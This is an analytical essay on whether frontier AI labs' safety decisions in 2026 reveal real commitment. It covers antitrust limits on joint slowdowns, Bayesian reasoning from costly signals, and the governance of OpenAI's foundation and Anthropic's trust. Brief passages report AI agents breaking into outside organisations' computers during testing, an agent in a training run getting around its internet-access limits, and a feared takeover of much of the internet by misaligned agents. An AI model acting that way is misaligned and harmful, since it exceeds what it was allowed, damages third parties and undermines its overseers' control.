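| Exceptions for a careless rival | Google DeepMind and OpenAI adopted versions | None, since they relax a duty |
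| A promise to stop regardless of rivals | Anthropic gave up its own | Possibly the company's position in the race |
| Refusing certain military uses | OpenAI accepted the work with disputed limits | A large customer |
| Promising to embed evaluators | OpenAI followed the same day | Low until evaluators ask for sensitive data |

Rivals copy documents and promises fastest. They copy technical safeguards once one company has shown how to build them without making its product much worse. They almost never copy measures that require giving up time or a major customer, and the companies that paused or delayed in 2026 mostly did so after incidents of their own. Anthropic deserves some credit on this evidence, but the half point in the earlier tally for shared safety methods is easier to defend for filters than for frameworks, because a company can publish a framework and then ignore it.

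### Whether antitrust law stands in the way

If labs won't adopt a costly measure alone, they could agree to adopt it together. US antitrust law makes this risky. The Sherman Act forbids agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade, and a pact to delay new models looks a lot like an agreement to limit output, which courts usually condemn.

Good intentions are a poor defence in antitrust cases. In 1978, the Supreme Court ruled against the National Society of Professional Engineers, whose members had agreed not to compete on price when bidding for work. The society argued that low bids would lead to unsafe buildings. The court answered that antitrust law is based on the assumption that competition is beneficial, and that only Congress can decide otherwise. A group of labs that said competition made AI too dangerous would be making a similar argument.

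Antitrust law still allows a company to slow down on its own, and a rival to do the same after reading about it, provided they haven't agreed to. OpenAI's matching pledge in September could have come about this way. Companies can also usually ask the government together for stricter rules, and courts tolerate shared technical standards more than limits on output. Antitrust law is therefore a bigger obstacle to a joint slowdown than to sharing test methods or information about attacks.

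It is harder to tell whether antitrust law has prevented an agreement. A lab that doesn't want to slow down can use the law as an excuse, just as it can blame its investors. But companies can ask the Justice Department in advance whether it would challenge a particular plan, and they can ask Congress for an exemption. If a lab blames the law without having tried either, outsiders have little reason to believe it.

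## Inferring motives from costly decisions

A lab can nearly always give a respectable reason for what it does, so outsiders learn more about its motives from decisions that require it to give something up. Such a decision is a costly signal of a motive if a company without that motive would be unlikely to make the same sacrifice. A promise to be careful is usually not a costly signal, because a careless company can make the same promise without giving anything up.

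### How much one decision can show

Suppose we think a lab is as likely to be committed as self-interested. A committed lab will give up profit to make AI safer, while a self-interested lab takes only the precautions that pay. The lab then delays a model, which we would expect from 80% of committed labs in its position and 50% of self-interested ones. If there were 100 labs of each kind, 130 would delay, and 80 of those would be committed. Our confidence that this lab is committed should therefore rise from 50% to 80/130, or about 62%.

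Now suppose the lab gives up a large contract instead, which 60% of committed labs would do but only 10% of self-interested ones. Of the 70 labs that would give up the contract, 60 are committed, so our confidence that this lab is committed rises to about 86%. Fewer committed labs would do this than would delay a model, but it is much better evidence because self-interested labs so rarely do it.

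In general, we multiply the odds that a lab is committed by

(share of committed labs that would act this way) / (share of self-interested labs that would)

The ratio is 1.6 for the delay and 6 for the contract. The delay alone would raise a sceptic's confidence from 20% to 29%, and the lost contract alone would raise it from 20% to 60%. People who start with very different levels of confidence can therefore agree about everything a lab has done and still disagree about its motives.

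The size of the loss matters only because it deters self-interested labs. We learn almost nothing about a lab's motives from an expensive pause if continuing would have cost the lab more. A decision not to delay is also evidence. Of the labs that didn't delay, 20 would be committed and 50 self-interested, so our confidence that such a lab is committed would fall to 29%.

### The break-ins of summer 2026

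During 2026, AI agents from four of the five labs got into other organisations' computers while the labs were testing or training them. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* lists the disclosures. On 21 July, OpenAI announced that its models had broken into Hugging Face. On 30 July, Anthropic reported that Claude had entered three organisations, which it didn't name. On 5 August, Meta disclosed a break-in at another company. On 18 September, Google said that Gemini had got into three companies in May. On 28 September, the evaluator Transluce reported attempts on a Canadian government website that resembled the behaviour of OpenAI's agents, but it did not confidently attribute them to OpenAI.

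Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, wrote that nobody was hurt at Hugging Face and that the economic damage was minimal. Tahiti Infos' *Anthropic a ralenti le rythme de développement de ses nouveaux modèles d‘IA* says the intrusions had no significant consequences up to the end of November. Amodei was more worried that within 6 to 12 months, a more capable group of agents, as badly aligned as OpenAI's, might take over much of the internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

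Accidents are evidence of a lab's competence more than its motives, because they are unintended. But a lab does decide how hard to look for accidents and when to admit them. Hugging Face had already detected the intrusion when OpenAI took responsibility for it, and Google disclosed its break-ins only after the Wall Street Journal asked about them. Anthropic found its own by reviewing 141,000 test runs. That is somewhat better evidence of commitment to safety, although OpenAI's announcement nine days earlier had given every lab a selfish reason to find its accidents before a victim or an investigator did.

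### The training pauses

OpenAI announced on 18 August that it had paused part of its training for two weeks, and it held back its largest planned run until 28 August. At the end of August, Anthropic said it had stopped outside cybersecurity tests and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. In September, an agent in one of OpenAI's training runs got around the limits on its internet access. OpenAI stopped that run and said it would pause all other tool-based training, testing and use of its most capable models.

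We can estimate how much such a pause sets a company back by comparing it with the lead the company might lose. Amodei says that leading American labs are rarely more than a few months apart. If a typical lead is three months, a two-week pause shortens it by at most about 15%, and by less if other work continues.

The selfish reasons to pause were strong. OpenAI already faced state investigations, and a second serious break-in could have harmed it far more than a two-week pause. A court would probably treat a company more harshly if it had known about the fault and carried on. Both companies were also preparing to go public, and neither would have wanted a new scandal while selling shares. A self-interested lab would therefore have paused almost as readily as one committed to safety.

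### Shelving GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October, but stopped on 28 September after its researchers raised safety concerns. According to KTVU, the company said it had to balance the model's abilities against its unauthorised behaviour.

The decision cost OpenAI perhaps one or two months of the extra revenue a better model would have earned. OpenAI released the newer Astra 6.2 and Sol 6.2 in November, as Mowshowitz mentions in *AI #196*, and kept selling the older Astra in the meantime. Its engineers could presumably reuse much of their work on 6.1 in its successor.

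Customers also had good reason not to want an agent that exceeded its instructions. Once OpenAI's researchers had objected to a release, anyone the agent later harmed could have used those objections as strong evidence in a lawsuit. The decision does suggest that the researchers had some influence over a release, which is useful to know whatever the executives' motives were.

### Withholding Mythos

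Anthropic gave up more with Mythos, a model it described in April as too dangerous for the public. According to Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a critical blog post by a software developer, the company held the model back from February to June. Four months is longer than the usual gap between leading American labs. Amodei later wrote that Anthropic had probably lost "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead" by holding Mythos back.

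Withholding Mythos may have cost Anthropic less than the length of the delay suggests. A lab can still use a withheld model in its own research, so it loses sales but its research is not necessarily delayed. Amodei says Mythos had found 271 new security weaknesses in the Firefox browser and thousands more inside private companies, so some organisations could benefit from it before its general release. Anthropic's sales were also growing much faster than he had planned for, and the company may not have had enough computing power to offer Mythos widely.

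Liability is again a plausible selfish motive, because criminals might have used the same skill to attack those companies. Calling a model too dangerous to release also advertises its abilities. But these advantages didn't require a four-month wait. A company interested mainly in money could have advertised the danger, added some filters and released the model in April, so the length of the delay is better evidence of commitment than the warning is.

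The precaution didn't work perfectly. An unauthorised group got access to Mythos on the day Anthropic announced it.

### The September and November essays

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September, Amodei proposed three steps, but Anthropic committed on its own only to the first, which was to admit embedded evaluators. The second required other companies and democratic governments to cooperate, and the third required an understanding with China. He argued that a coordinated slowdown would give labs time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". This is a good reason to want coordination, but it also means a lab gives up very little by asking for it.

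Some readers called the essay a marketing ploy before the listing. Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, mentions that interpretation but takes Amodei's worries at face value. He also notes that Anthropic and OpenAI were well ahead of everyone else at the time. A company in that position might favor a slowdown for selfish reasons, because it would help the company keep its lead.

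The second essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), appeared on 30 November, and by then Anthropic had acted alone in several ways. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* and Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* give the details:

- Anthropic moved the start of its next model's pretraining, the long first stage of training, from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. The company will wait longer if it isn't satisfied with its safety and security by January.
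- For 14 days after it trains a model that advances the frontier, it won't use that model in research to make later models more capable. Safety work is exempt.
- It paused the general release of new frontier models and put off the full internal use of one.
- It moved dozens of technical staff to alignment, security and monitoring, and is moving more than 100 others. It also fixed over 18,000 security issues in its own systems.

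Amodei said that neither an incident nor a credible fear of one had led to the delay. If that is true, the delay is more informative about motives than the summer's pauses.

Six weeks is almost half of a three-month lead, and Amodei called the delay "very substantial". But he acknowledged in a note that smaller research projects were continuing and would make up for some of the lost time, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026). If they recover two weeks, the net delay is about a month.

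The 14-day wait is a much smaller sacrifice, because Anthropic's researchers can keep using the previous model. If a new model would make their work 10% faster than the old one does, they would lose 1.4 days of progress by waiting 14 days, and 6 to 9 days by waiting the 60 to 90 days that Amodei wants Congress to require. They would lose more if the new model were much better at research than the old one, which is the situation Amodei fears.

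### The prospectus and the missing calendar

Tech Trenches points out that Anthropic had described the delay before 30 November, in its public prospectus of 26 October. In it, the company said it had "recently" put off pretraining a new model "for more than a month" to protect its weights from theft. It listed the delay among the risks to investors, along with a warning that safety measures "could slow our capability gains relative to competitors" and reduce revenue.

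The prospectus makes it less likely that Anthropic invented the delay later to improve its image. False statements to investors can lead to lawsuits, so even Tech Trenches believes the company delayed something. But the warnings about cost are weak evidence of its motive. Any company selling shares wants to list whatever might reduce its profits, because investors could otherwise complain that they weren't told.

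Protecting the weights is also in Anthropic's interest, because a thief who copied them would get, for almost nothing, a model that cost the company a fortune. In the essay, Amodei gave alignment as a second reason for the delay. A self-interested lab would have less reason to wait for alignment, unless it expected customers to notice the difference.

Outsiders still can't check the dates. As Tech Trenches notes, nobody outside the company saw the original November schedule or will see when pretraining starts. Anthropic also decides for itself which projects count as safety work during the 14 days. An embedded evaluator could check all this, but Amodei doesn't say that one will.

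In the first example, 80 of 100 committed labs and 50 of 100 self-interested labs delayed. Suppose another 20 self-interested labs announced a delay without making one. Then 80 of the 150 labs announcing a delay would be committed, so an outsider's confidence that a lab is committed would rise to only 53% after seeing just its announcement, instead of 62%.

### The rise in the share price

Anthropic's shares were up about 8% in early trading on 30 November, at $98.85. If investors had rewarded the company for its caution, the delay might have been a good way to make money.

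But the shares were about to join an important stock index compiled by MSCI. Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic To Join MSCI Large Cap And FTSE Global Indexes* had reported ten days earlier that MSCI would add Anthropic at the close of trading on 30 November. Funds that track an index have to buy a company's shares when it joins. Wang (2026), in *Anthropic may take longer than SpaceX to join major stock indices*, cites an estimate that funds tracking various indexes would buy more than $19 billion of Anthropic's shares in its first month.

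The shares were also already recovering before the essay appeared. *Anthropic-Aktie vor dem Sprung in den NASDAQ 100* (2026) gives a low of $73.85 on 25 November. An 8% rise to $98.85 implies a previous price of about $91.50, so the shares had already gained about 24% from that low. They rose another 8.3% on 3 December, the day Nasdaq announced that Anthropic would join the Nasdaq 100.

Tech Trenches accepts that nobody can separate the essay's effect from the index's, but still concludes that investors did not see the six-week delay as a cost. That conclusion is too strong, because investors had been able to read about the delay since October, so the price probably reflected it already, and heavy buying by index funds could have hidden a fall. The day's trading is therefore almost no evidence of Anthropic's motives or of what the delay cost.

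### What Google released meanwhile

Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a hostile account of Amodei's plan. Google says the last of them, Gemini 4 Neon, ranked first on an index of coding agents. Mowshowitz reports very positive feedback from its users. In September, Logan Kilpatrick of Google said the company was "seeing all these early signs of recursive self-improvement".

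These releases make Anthropic's delay look more expensive, because coding tools are one of its main products. They are weak evidence about Google's motives, because a committed lab that thought its models were safe would also have released them, and outsiders don't know whether Google had warnings like those about GPT-6.1 Astra. Google also said nothing about its May break-ins until a newspaper asked. That is stronger evidence about its motives, since a committed lab would have had less reason to wait.

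### Sacrifices that might buy favourable rules

Anthropic's critics suspect that it accepts small losses now to get laws that will protect it later. Tech Trenches argues that a rich company can easily afford evaluators, government tests and waiting periods, while a lab trying to catch up has far less money for them. Mother Jones' *Anthropic’s AI safety bill has an alarming threshold for government action* (2026) reports that Anthropic spent more lobbying Congress in the first half of 2026 than in all of 2025.

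The best evidence for this suspicion is a draft bill that Anthropic showed to congressional offices and that leaked in October. It would have set a high threshold for blocking a model and overridden some state laws, whereas Amodei, in his November essay, asked Congress to let states go further. Anthropic's head of federal affairs responded by promising changes and saying that the draft didn't contain everything the company wanted. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, thought even offering such a compromise was a bad sign.

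UA.News also cites the economist Alex Tabarrok, who replies that companies usually capture regulation slowly and in private, while the argument over AI is public. The essays are public, as he says, but Anthropic circulated its draft privately until somebody leaked it.

OpenAI made its own appeal on 30 November, when Altman and Brockman called for limits on how far AI may surpass people and said the company would rather never build superintelligence than lose control of it. They gave no threshold or timetable and named nobody to enforce the limits. The statement did not require OpenAI to give up anything that day, so a self-interested lab could have made it just as easily.

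### Calvin's list and Amodei's

In October Nathan Calvin, an AI safety advocate who investigates the labs, asked what kind of company Anthropic really was. Amodei answered at length, and Mowshowitz published the exchange. Calvin's list had nine items:

- a team designing Anthropic's own chips
- deals for $500 billion of computing
- Claude's lead role in 26% of the company's AI development tasks
- heavy spending on computing to speed up its own research
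- the new safety framework, without the old promise to stop
- a weaker second framework written to comply with the law, with no binding rules on internal use
- a letter to Congress that blamed Claude's break-ins on a misconfiguration, not on misaligned goals, and that Anthropic later retracted in part
- a remark that "you can't do safety from second place"
- the draft bill

Amodei replied that the first four were ordinary business and older than his call for a slowdown. He defended the two frameworks as necessary for flexibility and admitted that the company could have handled the last three better. Then he gave a list of decisions from the past year that he said had been expensive and had made AI safer:

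- supporting California's law on frontier AI when regulation was unpopular
- strict filters against biological weapons
- delaying Mythos
- an essay on AI policy
- refusing the Pentagon's terms
- supporting limits on chip exports
- refusing to sell to Chinese companies
- publishing detailed reports on its models
- giving 5% in stock to a public benefit fund

Amodei thinks his list far outweighs Calvin's. But both men chose their examples to support a conclusion, so adding them up won't settle the matter. For each example, we have to ask how much more often one kind of lab would do it than the other.

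Calvin's first four items fail that test because any lab that wants to stay at the frontier needs chips and computing power, whether it aims to make money or to make AI safer. Those items matter to the separate question of how much Anthropic speeds up AI. The draft bill and the weaker framework support his case better, because a lab committed to safety has less reason to write rules that require little of it.

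Self-interest could easily explain several of Amodei's examples. Limits on chip exports, for instance, hurt Anthropic's Chinese competitors. Refusing to sell to Chinese companies also keeps Claude away from those competitors, but Amodei says it cost Anthropic several hundred million dollars when that was a significant part of its revenue. The Pentagon dispute is his best example, because Anthropic lost a very large customer by refusing.

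Mowshowitz agrees that Amodei's examples came at substantial cost and doesn't think any of them was a scheme. He adds that in several cases other considerations forced Anthropic's decision, sometimes in ways the public couldn't see. If he is right, those cases are weaker evidence of Anthropic's motives than they look, because the company might have chosen differently if it had been free to. A better test would include every occasion in the year when safety and revenue conflicted, especially those when Anthropic chose revenue and nobody outside noticed, but neither man could list them all.

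### Which decisions separate the motives

The next table gives rough judgments of how often each kind of lab would have acted the same way, and how confident we should be afterwards if we start at 50%. Nobody can measure these percentages, and readers can replace any they disagree with.

| Decision | Committed lab | Self-interested lab | Confidence afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pausing training after an incident | 95% | 80% | 54% |
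| Shelving GPT-6.1 Astra | 85% | 60% | 59% |
| Withholding Mythos for four months | 70% | 30% | 70% |
| Delaying pretraining by six weeks | 80% | 50% | 62% |
| Waiting 14 days before using a new model | 70% | 50% | 58% |
| Refusing the Pentagon's terms | 60% | 10% | 86% |
| Circulating the draft bill | 30% | 60% | 33% |

Only the Pentagon refusal is strong evidence about motive, and its strength depends on a guess about what share of self-interested labs would also have refused. If 30% would have, perhaps to keep their staff, confidence that the lab is not self-interested rises only to 67%.

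A single selfish strategy could explain most of the decisions in the five Anthropic rows, because a reputation for caution is valuable. In his second essay, Amodei says that many recruits joined Anthropic because of some responsible practice, and that he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. A self-interested lab that had found out how well this works would withhold Mythos, delay a training run and perhaps give up a contract too. Multiplying the five rows' ratios would bring our confidence to 94%, but that treats each decision as separate evidence. The true figure for Anthropic is therefore probably well below 94%, though above 50%. The evidence for OpenAI is weaker, since its pauses and the shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra both followed trouble that it had strong selfish reasons to contain.

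Some of the decisions that reduce risk the most are among the weakest evidence of a company's motives. If Anthropic's 18,000 fixes make a dangerous model harder to steal, everyone is safer, even if the company only wanted to protect its own property. OpenAI's customers were safer without GPT-6.1 Astra, whether the company was worried about harm to them or to itself. The Mythos delay gave companies time to repair weaknesses before more people could exploit them. By contrast, the Pentagon refusal is the best evidence of commitment, but it may have reduced risk very little because OpenAI supplied the department instead.

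The effect of the six-week delay depends on how Anthropic uses the time and on whether its rivals use it to get ahead. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, calls Amodei's essay a step in the right direction but thinks that making the risk very small will take many years of slowdown and an agreement with China. He would pause AI research and development as soon as possible. Amodei considers a pause infeasible and undesirable, but says Anthropic would stop if it concluded that it couldn't build AI safely. Mowshowitz, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that Amodei doesn't explain how the company would find this out, or why it would then stop. Stopping would be a far greater sacrifice for Anthropic than losing six weeks of lead or a government contract, so none of its decisions in 2026 is a close test of its promise to stop.

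## Testing whether a charter binds the company

A lab's legal structure might force it to stop even if we can't tell from its past decisions whether it would choose to. OpenAI and Anthropic have both adopted an older idea, which is to give some power over the company to people who are not supposed to profit from going ahead.

### Why buyers trust nonprofits

In *The Role of Nonprofit Enterprise* (1980), the law professor Henry Hansmann argued that nonprofits do well in trades where buyers can't easily judge what they are getting. Someone who pays a relief agency to feed famine victims overseas, for example, never sees whether the food arrives. An owner who can keep the profits has the opportunity and a reason to deliver less than he promised. A nonprofit's managers have the same opportunity, but the law forbids them to divide its surplus among themselves, so they gain less by cheating. Hansmann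 called this rule the nondistribution constraint.

AI safety fits the first half of the theory well. A customer can see whether a model writes good code, but not which safety tests the lab skipped. If the lab's managers couldn't keep the profits, they would have less reason to skip tests.

The second half fits AI labs badly. Hansmann's buyers choose whom to trust, but most of the people an AI catastrophe would harm have bought nothing from the lab. The constraint also removes only the financial motive, so a director who wants fame or victory over a rival can still pursue either at a nonprofit. And a nonprofit can't sell shares, which Hansmann recognised as a serious handicap in trades that need a lot of capital, and few businesses have ever needed as much as a frontier lab.

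OpenAI tried a compromise in 2019, when it capped its first investors' returns at 100 times their investment. Someone who invested $10 million could take out up to $1 billion, and until they reached that cap, they had the same interest in higher profits as any other shareholder. A public benefit corporation lets its owners keep all the profits. By Hansmann's reasoning, it deserves little more trust than an ordinary company unless someone without a financial stake has power over it.

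### OpenAI's foundation

A nonprofit, the OpenAI Foundation, appoints the directors of OpenAI's public benefit corporation and can remove them. When OpenAI restructured in October 2025, the foundation owned about 26% of the company and Microsoft about 27%, but control of the board didn't depend on those percentages.

The attorneys general of Delaware and California attached conditions to the restructuring. On safety and security questions, the company's directors must consider only the mission, not the shareholders' financial interest. A safety committee of the foundation's board can order the company to hold back a model, which on paper is the strongest safety power at any of the five labs.

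However, the people who would use this power are mostly the people it is supposed to restrain. At the time of the restructuring, the foundation and the company had nearly the same directors, and Altman sat on both boards. The conditions required the boards to differ within a year, but only by a couple of seats. The foundation's wealth is also mostly OpenAI shares. Its directors can't keep the gains for themselves, but the foundation has more to give away if the company makes more money.

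### Anthropic's trust and its founders

Anthropic uses five classes of shares to divide power between its founders and a trust. According to Anthropic's prospectus, the Long-Term Benefit Trust elects and removes four of the seven directors. The trust is meant to have five trustees with no financial interest in the company, so Hansmann's reasoning applies to them, though not to the founders, staff or investors. The trustees serve one-year terms and choose their own successors.

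The seven founders jointly hold a single share that carries 50.1% of the votes on general matters, including the election of the other three directors. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* explains that each remaining founder has one vote on how to use it, so four founders who agree can win any ordinary shareholder vote. The Los Angeles Times complained that public shareholders would have no voice. They do have one vote per share, but they can't outvote the founders.

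If the trustees wanted to stop a release and Dario Amodei, the chief executive, didn't, they couldn't dismiss him themselves, as NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* points out. They would have to persuade their four directors to overrule or replace him, or replace any director who refused. This would take time, and it would work only if the trust had filled its board seats. In early October 2026, one was empty, which left three trust directors facing the two Amodeis and an investors' representative. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026) notes that the chief executive could break a tied vote under the rules then in force, so Amodei could have decided the matter if the board had split along those lines.

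In the original design, a large enough majority of shareholders could also change the trust's powers without the trustees' consent. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023) called this a "failsafe" against the trustees and said the required majority would grow as the technology became more powerful. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* objected that nobody outside the company knew how large the majority had to be, so the trust might be unable to do anything the shareholders strongly disliked.

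The prospectus changed who can overrule the trust. On thezvi's reading, the founders and employees can do so together. Employees vote on such matters through a special class of shares, almost entirely in proportion to the stock they have pledged to charity. They won't profit from that stock, but their chosen charities will, so they still have some reason to care about its price.

The trust becomes more powerful once most of the founders have left. The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?* (2026) reports that the directors will then divide into three groups with staggered three-year terms, so a hostile buyer would usually need two annual elections to replace a majority. This protects the company from outsiders, but the founders could remain in charge throughout the years when they expect to build the most dangerous systems.

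The trust's effect also depends on what its members know about AI. They include Ben Bernanke, a former chair of the Federal Reserve, who Anthropic says will contribute to its economic research. The board's safety and risk committee consists of the head of a drug company and a former White House official. thezvi thinks the trust looks like a good governance body but not an AI safety body. People with these backgrounds may be able to spot a conflict of interest but still have to rely on Anthropic's staff to tell them whether a model is dangerous.

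### Alphabet, SpaceX and Meta

Google DeepMind has no comparable body. It is part of Alphabet, where Google's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, hold just over half the votes. DeepMind's founders negotiated for years for a more independent legal structure, but Google ended the talks in 2021. Google's published principles don't bind it either, because it can change them without anyone else's consent. In February 2025, it dropped a 2018 promise not to build AI for weapons.

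xAI began as a benefit corporation in Nevada, but gave up that status by May 2024. It now belongs to SpaceX, which Musk runs and controls.

| Lab | Who chooses the directors | Who could stop a release that the chief executive wants |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | The foundation | The foundation's safety committee, or the board |
| Anthropic | The trust chooses four, and the founders' votes decide the other three | A majority of the board |
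| Google DeepMind | Alphabet's shareholders, mainly Page and Brin | Alphabet's executives or board |
| xAI | SpaceX's shareholders, mainly Musk | SpaceX's board, which Musk controls |
| Meta | Meta's shareholders, mainly Zuckerberg | The board, whose members Zuckerberg can replace |

Courts add little to these powers. Delaware law lets shareholders of a public benefit corporation sue directors who fail to balance its purpose against profit, but normally only if they own at least 2% of the stock or, in a listed company, $2 million of stock if that is less. The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026) valued Anthropic's outstanding shares at about $1.1 trillion at the offer price. At that value, the listing cut the stake needed for a lawsuit from about $22 billion to $2 million. But judges usually accept a decision by informed directors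 who have no conflict of interest, and people who own no shares can't bring this kind of case.

### The dismissal of Sam Altman

The hardest test of these powers so far came before most of them existed. On 17 November 2023, the board of OpenAI's nonprofit dismissed Altman by a vote of four of its six directors, saying that he had not been "consistently candid" with it. The board had the legal right to do this, and no court ever ruled otherwise.

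Microsoft, which had invested about $13 billion in OpenAI and supplied its computing power, offered to hire Altman and anyone who wanted to join him. More than 700 of roughly 770 employees threatened to leave. Many were about to sell shares in a deal that valued the company at $86 billion, and they stood to lose a lot of money if the deal collapsed. Within five days, Altman was chief executive again, and three of the four directors who had voted against him left the board.

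The directors controlled the company but not what made it valuable. They could have kept their seats, but they would probably have been left with hardly any staff and an angry supplier. Anthropic's trustees would face the same difficulty if they forced out Amodei, because the company's engineers could easily find work elsewhere and might well side with its founders.

It is less clear that financial interests overrode safety concerns in 2023. The board never cited a specific danger as its reason for removing Altman, and the interim chief executive who followed him said the directors had not removed him over a particular disagreement about safety. The directors also explained their decision so badly that even employees who worried about AI had little reason to support them. If a board had published a failed safety test and asked for a two-month delay, more staff might have stayed. After all,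 OpenAI's own researchers objected to GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026.

### The restructuring and Musk's lawsuit

OpenAI's charter constrained the company more when the pressure built slowly. In December 2024, the company proposed to give its nonprofit a valuable block of shares but take away its control. Investors wanted a simpler structure, and SoftBank's deal let it invest much less if the change didn't happen. The attorneys general of California and Delaware could challenge the plan because their offices protect charitable assets. After talks with them, OpenAI announced in May 2025 that the nonprofit would stay in control. OpenAI still dropped the cap on profits, so investors got much of what they wanted.

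The charter mattered here because officials who owned no shares, and whom OpenAI couldn't replace, had the power to enforce it. They may have to enforce it again. The restructured company removed the word "safely" from its mission statement, but Fried, a commentator interviewed by Fortune (2026), doesn't think this matters much because the foundation keeps its safety mandate and its veto. He is more concerned about the stock-market listing. If OpenAI's structure prevents it from listing at a good price, he wouldn't be surprised if it asked the attorneys general to change the agreement.

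Musk tried to enforce the original mission through the courts. He had given OpenAI about $38 million, and he claimed its leaders had betrayed a charitable trust and enriched themselves by turning it into a business. He first sued in California state court in February 2024, withdrew the case, and sued again in federal court that August. The trial opened in April 2026. In May, the jury found that he had waited too long to sue. The judge accepted the finding, and Musk said he would appeal.

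The verdict left the restructuring in place without settling whether OpenAI had broken its promises. It also showed how hard it is for a private person to enforce a charity's purpose. A donor has to notice a gradual change, decide that it amounts to a betrayal, and sue before the deadline. Musk owned a competing lab, which gave the jury a reason to doubt his motives, but a donor who had nothing to gain from weakening OpenAI would have had less reason to pay for years of litigation.

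### The AI Now Institute's comparison

In the AI Now Institute's study of November 2026, Lévesque compared the legal structures of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic with what the companies had done. She chose these companies because their structures differ and OpenAI's has changed over time. If structure had a strong effect, their behavior should have varied too when safety and profit conflicted. In her view, all three chose profit because AI is so expensive that they must keep raising money, and so have to satisfy their investors.

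The comparison is useful, but it covers only three companies, all facing the same pressure. It's hard to tell whether their structures had no effect or a small effect hidden by other differences between the companies. The claim that they always choose money is too strong, because Anthropic gave up a large customer when it refused the Pentagon's terms. But the refusal isn't clear evidence that Anthropic's structure works, because its founders were running the company at the time and might have made the same decision at an ordinary corporation.

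In *Coming Soon* (2026), which announces the study, Lévesque expects the incentive to put mission above profit to weaken further as the labs go public. But she adds that a listing gives outsiders new means of enforcement, such as shareholder activism and the stricter duties that securities law places on listed companies.

Anthropic's founders hold 50.1% of the votes, so activists can't win an ordinary vote against them. Activists can still ask awkward questions in public, or buy $2 million of stock and sue. Securities law is probably more useful. If a listed lab tells investors that it tests every model for dangerous abilities and then secretly stops, it risks lawsuits and penalties. But the law only requires the company to be truthful. Anthropic has told investors that advanced AI could threaten humanity's existence, so they would struggle to claim that it hid the risk. The law also compensates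 only people who lost money on the shares, not people the model harmed.

### Samin's case against Anthropic

Mikhail Samin, who campaigns on the dangers of AI, argued before the listing that Anthropic's governance doesn't justify the trust its staff place in it. He thinks the formal rules matter less than what the leaders want, and that the leaders have repeatedly let people believe in promises they later dropped.

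His main example is whether Anthropic would advance the frontier of AI capabilities. At least two early investors, including the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, left talks with Amodei believing that it would not. In March 2024, the company released Claude 3 Opus, which by Anthropic's own account did advance the frontier. Some employees have replied that holding back was only the company's strategy at the time, never an explicit commitment. They may be right, but several people understood Amodei in the same way, and he was asking some of them for money. No one can use a charter to enforce a promise that the company never wrote down, so the disagreement is a good reason to ignore oral assurances from any lab.

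Samin also points out that in 2023 Anthropic promised to act as if alignment might be extremely hard until it had good evidence to the contrary. It also promised to "sound the alarm" if it found that safety methods couldn't prevent a catastrophe. Samin asks what evidence would lead the company to that conclusion, and who would decide. Without answers, neither the trust nor the board can tell when management has broken the promise.

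Samin's criticism of the trust is partly out of date. He feared that the directors it appoints might have no power to dismiss the chief executive, because investors had a separate, unpublished agreement with the company. The prospectus confirms that the trust chooses most of the board, so it has a route to removing Amodei. But Samin's wider worry still applies, because the founders and employees can overrule the trust. He also found no sign that Reed Hastings, the Netflix co-founder whom the trust put on the board, cared much about extreme risks. Hastings is now the lead independent director.

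Finally, Samin accuses Anthropic of lobbying to weaken safety laws while publicly calling for regulation. He also suspects, on circumstantial evidence, that Amazon, a major investor, influenced Anthropic's position on a Californian bill in 2024. Anthropic gave its own reasons for wanting changes to the bill, and after legislators amended it, Amodei wrote that its benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks. That bill did not become law, but Anthropic later supported another Californian bill that did.

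The draft federal bill that leaked in October 2026 makes the lobbying charge more convincing. Wiblin's *Being a pain in the ass to (or in) AI companies* describes how hard the bill would have been to use. To halt a model's training, the Commerce Secretary would have had to sign off on a detailed case, take it to a single court in Washington, and prove that the danger was imminent and that nothing less restrictive would work. The order would have expired after 45 days, and the government would have had to prove its case again to renew it. A company that wanted somebody to be able to stop it would have little reason to ask for so many obstacles.

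Samin wants Anthropic's employees to treat it as an ordinary company in a race, and to demand stronger governance or leave. He doesn't conclude that it is worse than its rivals. Wiblin is more hopeful about such pressure. He says many people in the labs want to do the right thing, and the companies fear losing staff who decide they are working for the bad guys. A staff threat to leave brought Altman back in 2023, so employees may be the most effective enforcers of a charter if they agree with it.

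### Whether only profit-maximisers survive

Some critics think none of these arrangements make a difference. They argue that a lab can't stay at the frontier without enormous computing power, that only profit-seeking companies can supply it, and that those companies won't keep supplying a lab that passes up profits. On this view, any lab that stays at the frontier must maximise profit, or at least behave as if it did, and its charter will last only as long as it doesn't cost investors money.

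Anthropic's accounts show how strong the financial pressure is. The Tech Portal reports about $895 billion in commitments, nearly all for computing and infrastructure. Of that, $69.8 billion falls due within 12 months, slightly more than the roughly $68 billion Anthropic would take in over a year at its third-quarter 2026 pace. Many of the contracts require it to pay whether or not it uses the computing. If the trust's directors stopped a training run, the company would lose the benefit of the new model but still owe most of the money.

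But a company can pay its bills without maximising its profits. Anthropic held $131.8 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September, enough to cover the next year's commitments almost twice over. If it held back its best model for six months and lost a third of its revenue during that time, it would lose about $11 billion, or less than 9% of its reserves. It could afford several such pauses, although it might fall behind its rivals.

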